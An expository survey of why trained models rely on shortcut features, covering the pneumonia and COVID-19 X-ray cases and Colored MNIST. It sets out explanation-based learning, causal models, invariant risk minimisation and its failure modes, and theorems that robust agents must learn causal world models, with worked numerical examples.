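# Explanation-based learning and causal structure learning as routes to broader generalisation in AI

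## Why models learn shortcuts, and two proposed remedies

Trained AI models often rely on properties of the data that predict the answer well during training but fail elsewhere. Explanation-based learning and causal structure learning are two training approaches meant to address this weakness, so that models keep working when conditions change. Explanation-based learning adds to the training data some explanation of why each answer is right. Causal structure learning aims to model which variables influence which.

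A classifier learns from labelled examples. Its designers collect inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Any property of the input that helps to predict the label is a feature: the outline of a cow, the grass behind it, a word in a sentence. The examples come from some source with its own habits and accidents, and the probabilities with which that source produces inputs and labels make up the training distribution. The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all n examples and looks for the model f with the lowest average error:

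(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not distinguish a feature that will keep predicting the label from one that predicts it only because of how people gathered the data. The usual check, a test on held-out examples from the same source, doesn't distinguish them either. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a stricter standard, which requires a model to perform well on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A shortcut feature predicts the answer in training but stops doing so under some change the model should handle.

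### A pneumonia detector that used the hospital

Chest X-rays provide a well-documented example of a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health, then tested them on new X-rays from both sources and from a hospital network in Indiana. They scored each neural network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The one trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

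Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ranks patients only by hospital scores 0.861 on the mixed test set. Within a single hospital, where that rule is useless, the same network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The 0.931 therefore overstated how well the network could detect pneumonia from the lungs themselves, and its lower score on the Indiana images seems to come more from losing the hospital cue than from getting worse at that task.

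Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible by building training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When prevalence was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of that fall is uncertain, but the gap between the internal and Indiana scores was clear.

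A network can recognise the hospital from most parts of an image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it succeeded on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. When they divided each NIH image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with near certainty. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) repeats the popular explanation, which involves a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heatmaps that highlight the token come from the separate network, which hardly needed it, so cropping out the corner would not have removed the shortcut.

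Detectors for COVID-19 showed the same problem two years later. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, followed the approach of several published systems and found that half of the predictive performance was lost on X-rays from other hospitals. When they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted with the markers, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is direct evidence about the disease detector itself, unlike the token heatmaps. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or position, may hold in the new hospital too, in which case even an external test will miss them. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that evaluations of chest X-ray systems still tend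 to skip external tests and use test data from the same population as the training data.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the change in conditions being considered. The hospital's identity is a good predictor for a system used only in those two hospitals.

### Colored MNIST in numbers

Hospital data contain too many differences to track one by one, so much of the research uses a toy problem in which the experimenter sets every probability. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known one, Colored MNIST, which is built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random 25% of these labels are then flipped. Finally, each image is coloured red or green. The probability that the colour matches the final label depends on the environment,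 which is one of several data sources with different distributions, like the hospitals above.

| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

This recipe is a small structural causal model, which is a graph of variables with an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes. The digit's shape is a causal feature because it influences the label, the quantity being predicted. Colour is an anti-causal feature because the label influences it, as an illness causes a symptom.

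A model that uses only colour scores 85% across the two equal-sized training environments and 10% in the test environment, while one that uses only shape scores 75% in both training and test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for digit class and one for colour. In this simplified version, ERM cannot improve its training accuracy by combining the two. The bits disagree in 32.5% of the pooled training data. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all cases, and shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. Colour is therefore right in about 65% of disagreements, so the most accurate rule on the training distribution is to follow colour always. In the test environment, the bits disagree 70% of the time, and colour is right in fewer than 4% of those cases.

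Real networks came close to this. Those that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, a shift gap (accuracy in the new environment minus accuracy in the training environments) of about −70 points. No rule using only digit class and colour can exceed 85% in training, so the small excess presumably comes from memorised images. The same kind of network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. It could therefore learn shape, but ordinary training did little to encourage this when colour was available.

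### Why training favours easy features

In Colored MNIST the shortcut is the better predictor, so ERM uses it to minimise training error. But networks also rely on shortcuts that predict only as well as the alternative, or less well.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the case of equal predictors with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on held-out pictures from the same source. When the experimenters moved the objects to new positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position. It could learn this shortcut because it was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional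 network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have done so.

To find out what makes a feature easy, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They measured how well a simple linear readout could recover each property from the upper layers of a network, before and after training. Even in untrained networks, colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on labels that two properties each predicted perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, matching that order. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to recover than it had been before training.

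The second experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more accurate one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one, an exclusive-or, which is informative only when its bits are combined. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature was nearly useless, the network relied on the hard one, so it was able to learn that feature. But once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on that instead, even though this made it less accurate on the training distribution itself.

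Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why training might stop at a worse solution. The standard loss function for classification gives a network little push to keep learning once a simple predictor works, and there is evidence that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours simple functions. They compare this to the linguists' "Principle of Least Effort", the tendency of speakers to drift towards forms that are easier to say. The comparison is loose, and "easy" has no definition that holds across settings. Standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rely on texture more than shape, the reverse of what Hermann and Lampinen found with synthetic images. Hermann and Lampinen also used small networks, and only 256 training examples in the bit-string experiment. The more modest point that carries over is that a network won't necessarily use a feature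 just because it is present and predictive.

### What the labels leave open

When a model relies on an easy but less accurate feature, the problem is in principle one of optimisation. Better training could find the more accurate rule, because that rule has a lower error on the training data. Confounded features are a harder case because they always occur together in training, so the data cannot show which one matters. If colour and shape agreed on every training image, the rules "go by colour" and "go by shape" would give the same output on each image and hence the same average error. Even a million more images of the same kind would not distinguish them. Which rule the model learns then depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the architecture and training procedure, and the experiments above suggest which kind of feature this bias usually favours.

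Several of the published COVID-19 systems that DeGrave and colleagues examined used positive images that all came from one collection and negative images that all came from another. Every systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of the markers or the way patients stood, therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis.

So the missing information has to come from outside the labels. An explanation can supply it by identifying the feature that matters. Here, an explanation means training information about why an answer or action is right. It can be a marked region of the input, such as a radiologist's outline of the affected lung. An attribution map estimates how much each part of the input affected the model's output, and training can penalise the model when its map gives weight to parts outside the marked region. An explanation can also be text, as when a language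 model learns to write a rationale, a free-text explanation, along with its answer. Or it can be a prediction target, an extra output that the model learns to predict and that is needed only during training. For example, an agent that has to pick the odd object out of a group can also learn to predict which property makes it odd.

The forms of explanation overlap, since a sentence can serve as a prediction target, but they do not carry the same information. A marked region would not help in Colored MNIST, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The sentence "the label depends on the shape of the digit" would distinguish shape from colour, if training connects the sentence to how the model classifies.

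Causal structure learning tries to find the relevant feature without anyone naming it. One source of evidence is intervention, which means deliberately setting a variable and observing what changes. Randomly recolouring a digit leaves its label unchanged, whereas changing the digit itself tends to change the label. Causal discovery means working out a whole graph of causes from data, with or without such interventions. The other source of evidence is variation between environments. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. The difference between environments shows that colour is unreliable without any test data, but pooling them hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset for invariant risk minimisation, a method that tries to use it.

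Explanations require someone who already knows which feature matters, while comparing environments works only if the shortcut predicts the label better in one than in another. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, comparing them would have revealed nothing. In the COVID-19 collections, source and diagnosis coincide, so comparing sources could not help, but a radiologist's marks still could.

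### The cup: learning from one explained example

Learning from explanations is older than deep learning, and its original form came with a guarantee. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) unified several programs that could derive a general rule from a single example. They credit the phrase "explanation-based generalization" to Gerald DeJong, who used it in 1981 for his own method. Their key words also include the broader term "explanation-based learning". DeJong and Mooney's *Explanation-Based Learning*, published in the journal's next issue, set out six problems with the unified framework, chiefly in how it treated usable form, the organisation of knowledge and learning from observation. It also offered a different method of generalising.

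One of the examples in Mitchell and colleagues is learning to recognise a cup by sight. The program starts with four things. It has a goal concept, given by function: a cup is anything liftable, stable and an open vessel. It has one training example, a particular object that belongs to Edgar, is light, and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that points upwards. The third input is a domain theory, a set of general rules about objects:

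- A light thing with a handle is liftable.
- A thing with a flat bottom is stable.
- A thing with an upward-pointing hollow is an open vessel.

Finally, an "operationality criterion" requires the learned rule to mention only structural features that a vision system could detect.

The program first proves that Edgar's object is a cup. It is liftable because it is light and has a handle, stable because its bottom is flat, and an open vessel because of the hollow. The owner and the colour appear nowhere in the proof, so they drop out. Next the program works backwards through the proof to find the general conditions under which each step holds, which here amounts to replacing the particular object with a variable x:

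light(x) and has-handle(x) and has-flat-bottom(x) and has-upward-hollow(x) → cup(x)

A learner that compared examples would need to see cups with many owners to rule out "belongs to Edgar". Explanation-based learning needs only one example, and its result does not depend on how often features appear in the training data. If the domain theory is true everywhere, the rule holds under any change of distribution.

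The condition is demanding. The program deduces the rule from what it already has, so any fault in the theory or the goal concept carries over into the rule. The rule above classifies a light bucket as a cup, and it excludes a styrofoam cup without a handle because the proof covers only one way of being liftable. In another example from Mitchell and colleagues, the program learns when a box can safely rest on an end table. The theory gives end tables a default weight of 5, so the program concludes that anything whose volume times density is below 5 can go on any end table. This is false for a flimsy table. Mitchell and colleagues themselves thought it unrealistic to expect a strong enough theory for most real tasks. They described theories that are incomplete (the stock market), that require too much computation to reason with (chess from its rules alone), or that are inconsistent, as when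 a table's measured density and volume give a different weight from the default.

Modern explanation-based training mostly has no domain theory and no proof. A closer precursor is a program by Patrick Winston and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss for contrast. It learned the concept of a cup from annotated precedents: a brick with a note that its flat bottom made it stable, and a suitcase with a note that its handle made it liftable. From these it could build an explanation that was plausible but not deductively valid, and it still generalised. A neural network trained on people's explanations, given as marks or sentences, is in a similar position. The explanation may point to the right feature, but no logic ensures that the network uses it, so experiments have to test whether it does.

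### Self-explanation in people

Explanations are appealing partly because of how people learn. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave eighth-grade students a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system. Fourteen were prompted to explain each sentence to themselves, while ten read the passage twice to keep the time roughly equal. The students who explained improved more from pre-test to post-test. Those who produced the most explanations all formed a correct mental model of the circulation, but many of the others did not. The groups were small, and differences between the students themselves may partly account for the contrast between frequent and infrequent explainers, but the gain from prompting does not depend on that comparison.

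A later study, Williams and Lombrozo's *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), is closer to shortcut learning. Participants saw eight alien robots of two kinds. Body shape, square or round, was easy to notice and sorted 75% of the robots correctly. A subtler property, whether the feet were pointed or flat, sorted them all. In the first of three experiments, half of the 150 participants explained why each robot might belong to its kind, and half described it. Those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet, but those who described remembered the details of individual robots better. Explaining also helped people discover the rule in the other two experiments, where the comparison groups thought aloud or studied freely. Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining something means showing that it fits a general pattern, so people who explain look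 for patterns that cover every case.

Participants could have found the perfect rule from the eight robots alone. Explaining helped them get past an easy but inferior feature, a situation that corresponds to the bit-string experiment in networks. If two features had been perfectly confounded, explaining could not have helped them work out which one mattered unless they already had relevant knowledge. The participants also produced their own explanations, whereas in most machine-learning work the model trains on explanations supplied from outside.

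Searching for broad patterns can also hinder learning. When a pattern has real exceptions, people who are prompted to explain learn it less well because they overgeneralise the rule. *Eliciting explanations*, a 2016 review of the classroom and laboratory evidence, found a growing number of cases in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning but reduced others.

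## What theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

Experiments on people can suggest that explaining helps a learner to generalise, but a guarantee requires a theorem that states precisely what may change between training and use. Causal models provide a way to state this. Most of the theory concerns prediction from causes or learning from several environments. Less of it concerns explanations, though the same small examples show a good deal about when explanations help.

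### Interventions and the worst case

In symbols, each equation of a structural causal model has the form

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Nᵢ)

Nᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations, and the arrows from causes to effects never form a loop. An intervention, such as setting a variable to a fixed value, replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention produces a new distribution, so a single model describes a family of environments.

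Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables:

- X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂, which corresponds to colour in Colored MNIST. When σ² is 10, the least-squares predictor gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. Its mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for using the value of X₁ as the prediction. If an intervention then sets X₂ to 1,000,000, the least-squares prediction is wrong by about 900,000, while the mean squared error from using X₁ is still 10.

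A minimax criterion judges each predictor f by the environment in which it does worst:

worst-case error of f = maximum over all environments e of Rᵉ(f)

where Rᵉ(f) is the average error of f in environment e. If the interventions on the features can be arbitrary, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error is the one that uses all the direct causes of Y and nothing else. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proved that predicting from an invariant set of features is optimal in an adversarial setting. The direct causes form such a set when the interventions leave the target's own equation alone. For linear models, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) gives the result as an identity: the coefficients that minimise the worst-case squared error are the causal coefficients.

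In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove for squared error that no predictor has a smaller worst-case error across environments than one that outputs the average of Y given certain causal features in the input. They assume that this average, and the variance of Y around it, are the same in every environment, so the predictor's error always equals that variance. They also assume that in at least one possible environment the rest of the input adds no information about Y. In that environment no predictor can have an error below the variance, so none can have a smaller worst case.

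### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem is only as useful as its assumptions, and each of them can fail in ordinary data.

The guarantee that the causal function is minimax, meaning that it has the smallest worst-case error, requires that the data include all the direct causes, or at least that the missing ones do no harm. A missing cause that is unrelated to the inputs just adds noise. A hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome, is worse because it creates part of the association between them. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that the causal function is still minimax if the interventions cut the link between the inputs and the confounder or, in linear models, if they create unbounded variation in every direction of the inputs. Otherwise, another function may have a smaller worst-case error, though its distance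 from the causal function is limited by the strength of the confounding.

The equation for Y must also stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the amount of noise in Y to vary within a finite range, but the average of Y given its causes must not change. If a new drug alters how an infection leads to pneumonia, the guarantee no longer covers a predictor built on the causes of pneumonia.

A model that uses the right variables must still learn the function that connects them, even if that function is stable across environments. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the training environments together cover every value the causal factors can take. Neural networks trained by gradient descent do not reliably extend a nonlinear function beyond the range of their data, so a model trained only on adults could fail on children even if it used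 the right features.

Finally, the guarantee covers arbitrary shifts. If nobody ever intervenes on X₂ in the example above, ignoring it raises the error from 0.91 to 10 for no benefit. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) formalises this for the case where interventions affect only some of the variables. Under its conditions, there is a largest set of features whose relation to Y carries over to the new environment. This set can include features that are not causes of Y. For example, a symptom that a disease produces in the same way in every hospital is a good predictor of the disease.

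### How large a shift has to be

A small calculation shows where the balance tips. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a simulation which, with one feature of each kind, comes down to the equation

y = ax + s·r + noise

Suppose y = ax + sr + noise, where x is treated as the causal feature, r is treated as a non-causal one, and s controls the shift. Suppose also that x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, and that training takes place at s = 1. A linear model given both features learns ax + r, so its expected squared error in a new environment is (1 − s)² + 1. A model given only x learns ax, and its error is s² + 1.

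| s in the new environment | Error with both features | Error with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5 | 2 |

The x-only model performs better only when s is below one half. If a shift weakens the extra feature by a third, the model that relies on that feature still performs better, so an experimenter who tested only on such shifts would conclude that restricting a model to causal features hurts performance.

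In this example, r appears in the equation for y, so it is strictly speaking a cause of y. Changing s therefore changes y's mechanism, which the minimax theorem does not allow. The conclusion still holds in a corrected example. Let y = ax + h + noise, where h is hidden and has variance 1, and let r be a recorded proxy for h, also with variance 1, whose correlation with h is s. Changing s now affects only how r is generated. The model trained on both features at s = 1 has error 3 − 2s, and the x-only model has error 2 for every s, so the two errors are still equal at s = 1/2.

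A predictor can also use r partially. In the original equation, the predictor ax + c·r has error (s − c)² + 1. If s can be anything between 0 and 1, c = ½ limits the worst-case error to 1.25, compared with 2 for using r fully (c = 1) or dropping it (c = 0). If s can be anything between −1 and 1, c = 0 minimises the worst-case error.

Anchor regression applies this idea to linear models. It needs a recorded variable, the anchor, that drives the differences between environments, and it adds a penalty of adjustable weight λ to the usual squared error. According to *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021), setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and each larger λ minimises the worst-case error over interventions on the anchor up to some bounded strength. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches the causal coefficients, provided that the data can identify them. *Distributional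 robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) likewise suggests that models which trade some predictive power for causality may do well when the test distribution differs only moderately from the training one. So a user who can bound the likely shift should usually prefer a model between the ordinary predictor and the causal one, though the bound is difficult to know.

### Invariant risk minimisation

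All of this takes for granted that someone knows which features are causes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an attempt to find them by comparing environments. The model has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM minimises the total training error

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to the constraint that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment separately. In Colored MNIST, colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, so no single classifier on colour is best in both. Shape is equally reliable in both and passes.

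In the three-variable example, two environments are enough. Take σ² = 10 in one and σ² = 20 in the other. A linear predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ that cannot be improved by rescaling in either environment has to satisfy

σ²(v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂² = 0

for both values of σ². That is possible only if v₂ = 0 and v₁ is 0 or 1. The error term then rejects the useless zero predictor, which leaves the causal rule, "predict X₁". Pooling the two environments would have put most of the weight on X₂.

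The constraint in IRM nests one optimisation inside another, which makes it hard to train with directly. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero when scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance.

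The version of IRM with a single scaling factor uses a weaker test than the original, so a predictor can pass it without being invariant in the full sense. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found cases among its two-bit versions of Colored MNIST where this version failed to find the invariant predictor for that reason, even though the training environments were representative enough to determine it.

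Arjovsky and colleagues also proved conditions under which invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. Their theorem covers linear models, including ones where the inputs are scrambled mixtures of causes and effects. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r, the theorem requires at least d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. For 100 inputs and a representation of rank 10, that is 100 environments. They called the result pessimistic because two environments had often sufficed in their experiments. They had no equivalent result for nonlinear models.

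### When more data favours IRM

Ahuja and colleagues compared how many examples IRM and ERM need and found that the answer depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the whole input and the label does not. Both methods then reach the same solution with similar amounts of data, so there is no reason to prefer IRM.

When the inputs include anti-causal or confounded features, ERM converges to the wrong predictor, even with infinite data. IRM comes within a distance of order √ε of the invariant predictor, where ε is the slack allowed in its constraint. The number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes about sixteen times as many. The result covers linear and polynomial models and requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n input dimensions and a polynomial of degree p. A quadratic model with 100 inputs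 would need roughly 10,000 environments, whereas chest X-ray studies typically have two or three, one for each hospital that supplied data.

### How IRM fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied the case with fewer environments. In their model, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the dₑ environmental features relate to it differently across environments. The learner sees some mixture of the two groups and has unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure comes from the objective, not from a shortage of examples.

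For linear mixtures, if the number of training environments (E) is greater than the dimension of the environmental features (dₑ), every useful solution that meets the IRM constraint ignores those features, apart from degenerate cases. If E is dₑ or less and the environments' average signals are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM objective relies on environmental features.

Suppose two environmental features, such as colour and background, have equal noise. Their average signals have strengths 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, so their sum has strength 3 in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both environments, and it satisfies the IRM constraint as well as a classifier on a causal feature would. Adding the sum to the invariant features reduces the training error, so a predictor that includes it scores better under IRM. With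 a third environment of strengths 2 and 2, the sum would no longer be stable, and there would be more environments than environmental features. With many features and few environments, many combinations are stable by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that a predictor using only environmental features can meet the constraint and have a lower training error than the ideal invariant predictor, if those features are informative enough.

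For nonlinear models, there is a predictor that behaves like the ideal one near the training environments and like the ERM solution elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features, and one reasonable choice of how far "near" extends, it departs from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training input in a trillion, so the IRM penalty barely distinguishes the two. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it matches the ERM solution on nearly every input, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the correlations are reversed strongly enough. The same construction works against several later methods that replace the IRM penalty with a similar one.

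The linear result is stronger because relying on environmental features is the true optimum in that case, so better training makes the problem worse. In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a bad solution exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it. Even so, their theorem means we can't count on each new environment to eliminate some of the remaining wrong answers, as it does in the linear case. The theorem doesn't conflict with the positive results of Ahuja and colleagues, who restrict the models to polynomials and assume as many environments as those models need.

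Vuong and colleagues describe two conditions that a predictor must meet to be optimal in every possible environment. It must be optimal in all the training environments, and its representation must keep all the information about the causal factors. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Guaranteeing generalisation requires a further condition, such as training environments that cover every combination of causal and environmental factors, and nobody can check that it holds with only a few environments. A method that tries too hard to meet this further condition can also violate the necessary ones, for example by making the representations of two hospitals so similar that they lose information about the disease.

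### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The results so far concern whether a given method generalises. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead assumed an agent that already copes with many shifts, however it was trained, and asked what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing decisions. The environment can shift through interventions that change a variable without reference to the others, by fixing it, moving it by a set amount or flipping it, or through random mixtures of these changes. They proved that if the agent has zero regret under all of these shifts, its policies determine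 the entire causal model of everything upstream of the utility: the graph and all the probabilities, including relations between variables that the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition by induction. To keep control of the utility when its direct causes change, the agent must account for how those causes affect the utility. To cope with changes one step further upstream, it must account for the causes of those causes, and so on.

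In the proof, an observer extracts the model by offering the agent mixtures of shifts and recording where its decision flips. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet or dry, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The observer wants to know how likely the grass is to be dry when the sprinkler is off, which the agent has learned is 0.8. The observer announces that with probability q someone will turn the sprinkler off, and otherwise someone will soak the lawn. A bet on "dry" then wins with probability 0.8q and a bet on "wet" with probability 1 − 0.8q. The agent switches from "wet" to "dry" at q = 0.625, so the observer can calculate the unknown probability as 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

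Next, the sprinkler is on, and the agent usually bets "wet". The observer mixes this case with an intervention that keeps the lawn dry. If the agent changes its bet at q ≈ 0.556, the probability of wet grass with the sprinkler on is 0.9, so the probability of dry grass is 0.1. Since turning the sprinkler on moves the probability of dry grass from 0.8 to 0.1, the sprinkler influences the grass. Repeating such tests for every variable, with all the others held fixed, recovers the whole graph.

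The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the environment, since otherwise there is nothing to learn. It also requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that feed into the utility, which is true of classification but not of most robotics. Even then, it has exceptions in finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The proof assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if told, so the conclusion applies to it too.

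Richens and Everitt see the theorem as a justification for causal representation learning, which aims to train models whose internal features correspond to causal variables. The theorem does support that goal, since a model without the causal knowledge cannot be robust in this strong sense. But it does not show that teaching causal structure is the best way to achieve it, because the theorem applies whatever the training method. Richens and Everitt also point out that maximising reward across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, so the theorem could equally be used to argue for ordinary training on more varied data.

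Richens and Everitt's result assumes that the agent can cope with every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than performing well in, for example, one new hospital. They expect robustness to fewer shifts to reveal some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

Perhaps the most useful consequence for learning is that if robust performance requires a causal model that the training data cannot determine, no algorithm can guarantee that performance from those data alone. For example, a given joint distribution over two variables X and Y could arise from X causing Y or from Y causing X, and without further assumptions the distribution does not determine which. Training a classifier to handle interventions on both variables therefore involves causal discovery. Identifying the causal direction requires interventions, unlabelled data from the new environment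 or outside knowledge.

### Extensions to agents that act and remember

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the condition on the agent's decision, so its theorem covers agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and uses tools.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. They considered agents that pursue sequences of up to n subgoals and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Such an agent's choices determine P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, to within

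√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1. The bound shrinks with longer sequences even if the agent often fails. Richens and colleagues proved that no such model can be recovered from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. This result is about versatility within one environment, so it guarantees nothing if the environment changes.

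Agents in use are seldom told which environment they are in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that has to work this out from its own experience. For example, two buildings might have identical-looking junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. Any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive at the junction with different contents in its memory. The theorem gives a lower bound on this difference, which depends on how much a wrong turn hurts performance, how often good policies pass through the junction and how much the agent discounts the future. This requires much less than a causal model, since one bit of memory would be enough to distinguish the buildings. Yamin and colleagues also show that the memory contains an approximate model of what each action does, but only by assuming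 that the values of a rich family of auxiliary goals can be predicted from it.

An experiment from July 2026 fits the view that the causal model matters more than how an agent gets it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* compared models with and without the correct causal graph on matched data. Supplying the graph had no direct effect on out-of-distribution error when the models could observe everything, but it helped when observations were partial and when the layout of the environment changed.

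### Explanations as constraints on hypotheses

Learning theory treats training as a search through a class of hypotheses, the rules that a model could represent. An explanation can remove some of these rules, as environments do in IRM. For example, "the label depends only on the lungs" eliminates every rule that uses the rest of the image. One such sentence can exclude thousands of environmental features, whereas IRM in the linear case needs more environments than there are environmental features.

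Explanations can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In the comparison by Ahuja and colleagues, the number of examples ERM needs grows with log(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses and δ the accepted probability of failure. If an explanation reduces the class from 2¹⁰⁰ rules to 2¹⁰ and δ is 0.05, ERM needs about a seventh as many examples. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee et al., 2023) develops this idea for explanations that restrict a model's gradient, meaning how its output responds to small changes in each input. It shows that, for linear models and two-layer networks, such constraints reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, and therefore tighten the bound on the error. These bounds apply to new data from the training distribution.

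The benefit outside that distribution is different because it comes from ruling out hypotheses that more data would never remove. Suppose y = 2x + noise, where the noise and both features again have variance 1, and r equals x on every training example. Any weights on x and r that sum to 2 fit equally well, with a training error of 1. In a new environment where r varies independently of x, such a predictor with weight w on r has an error of 2w² + 1.

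| What the learner is told | Weight on x | Weight on r | Training error | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "r does not matter" (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "x does not matter" (wrong) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

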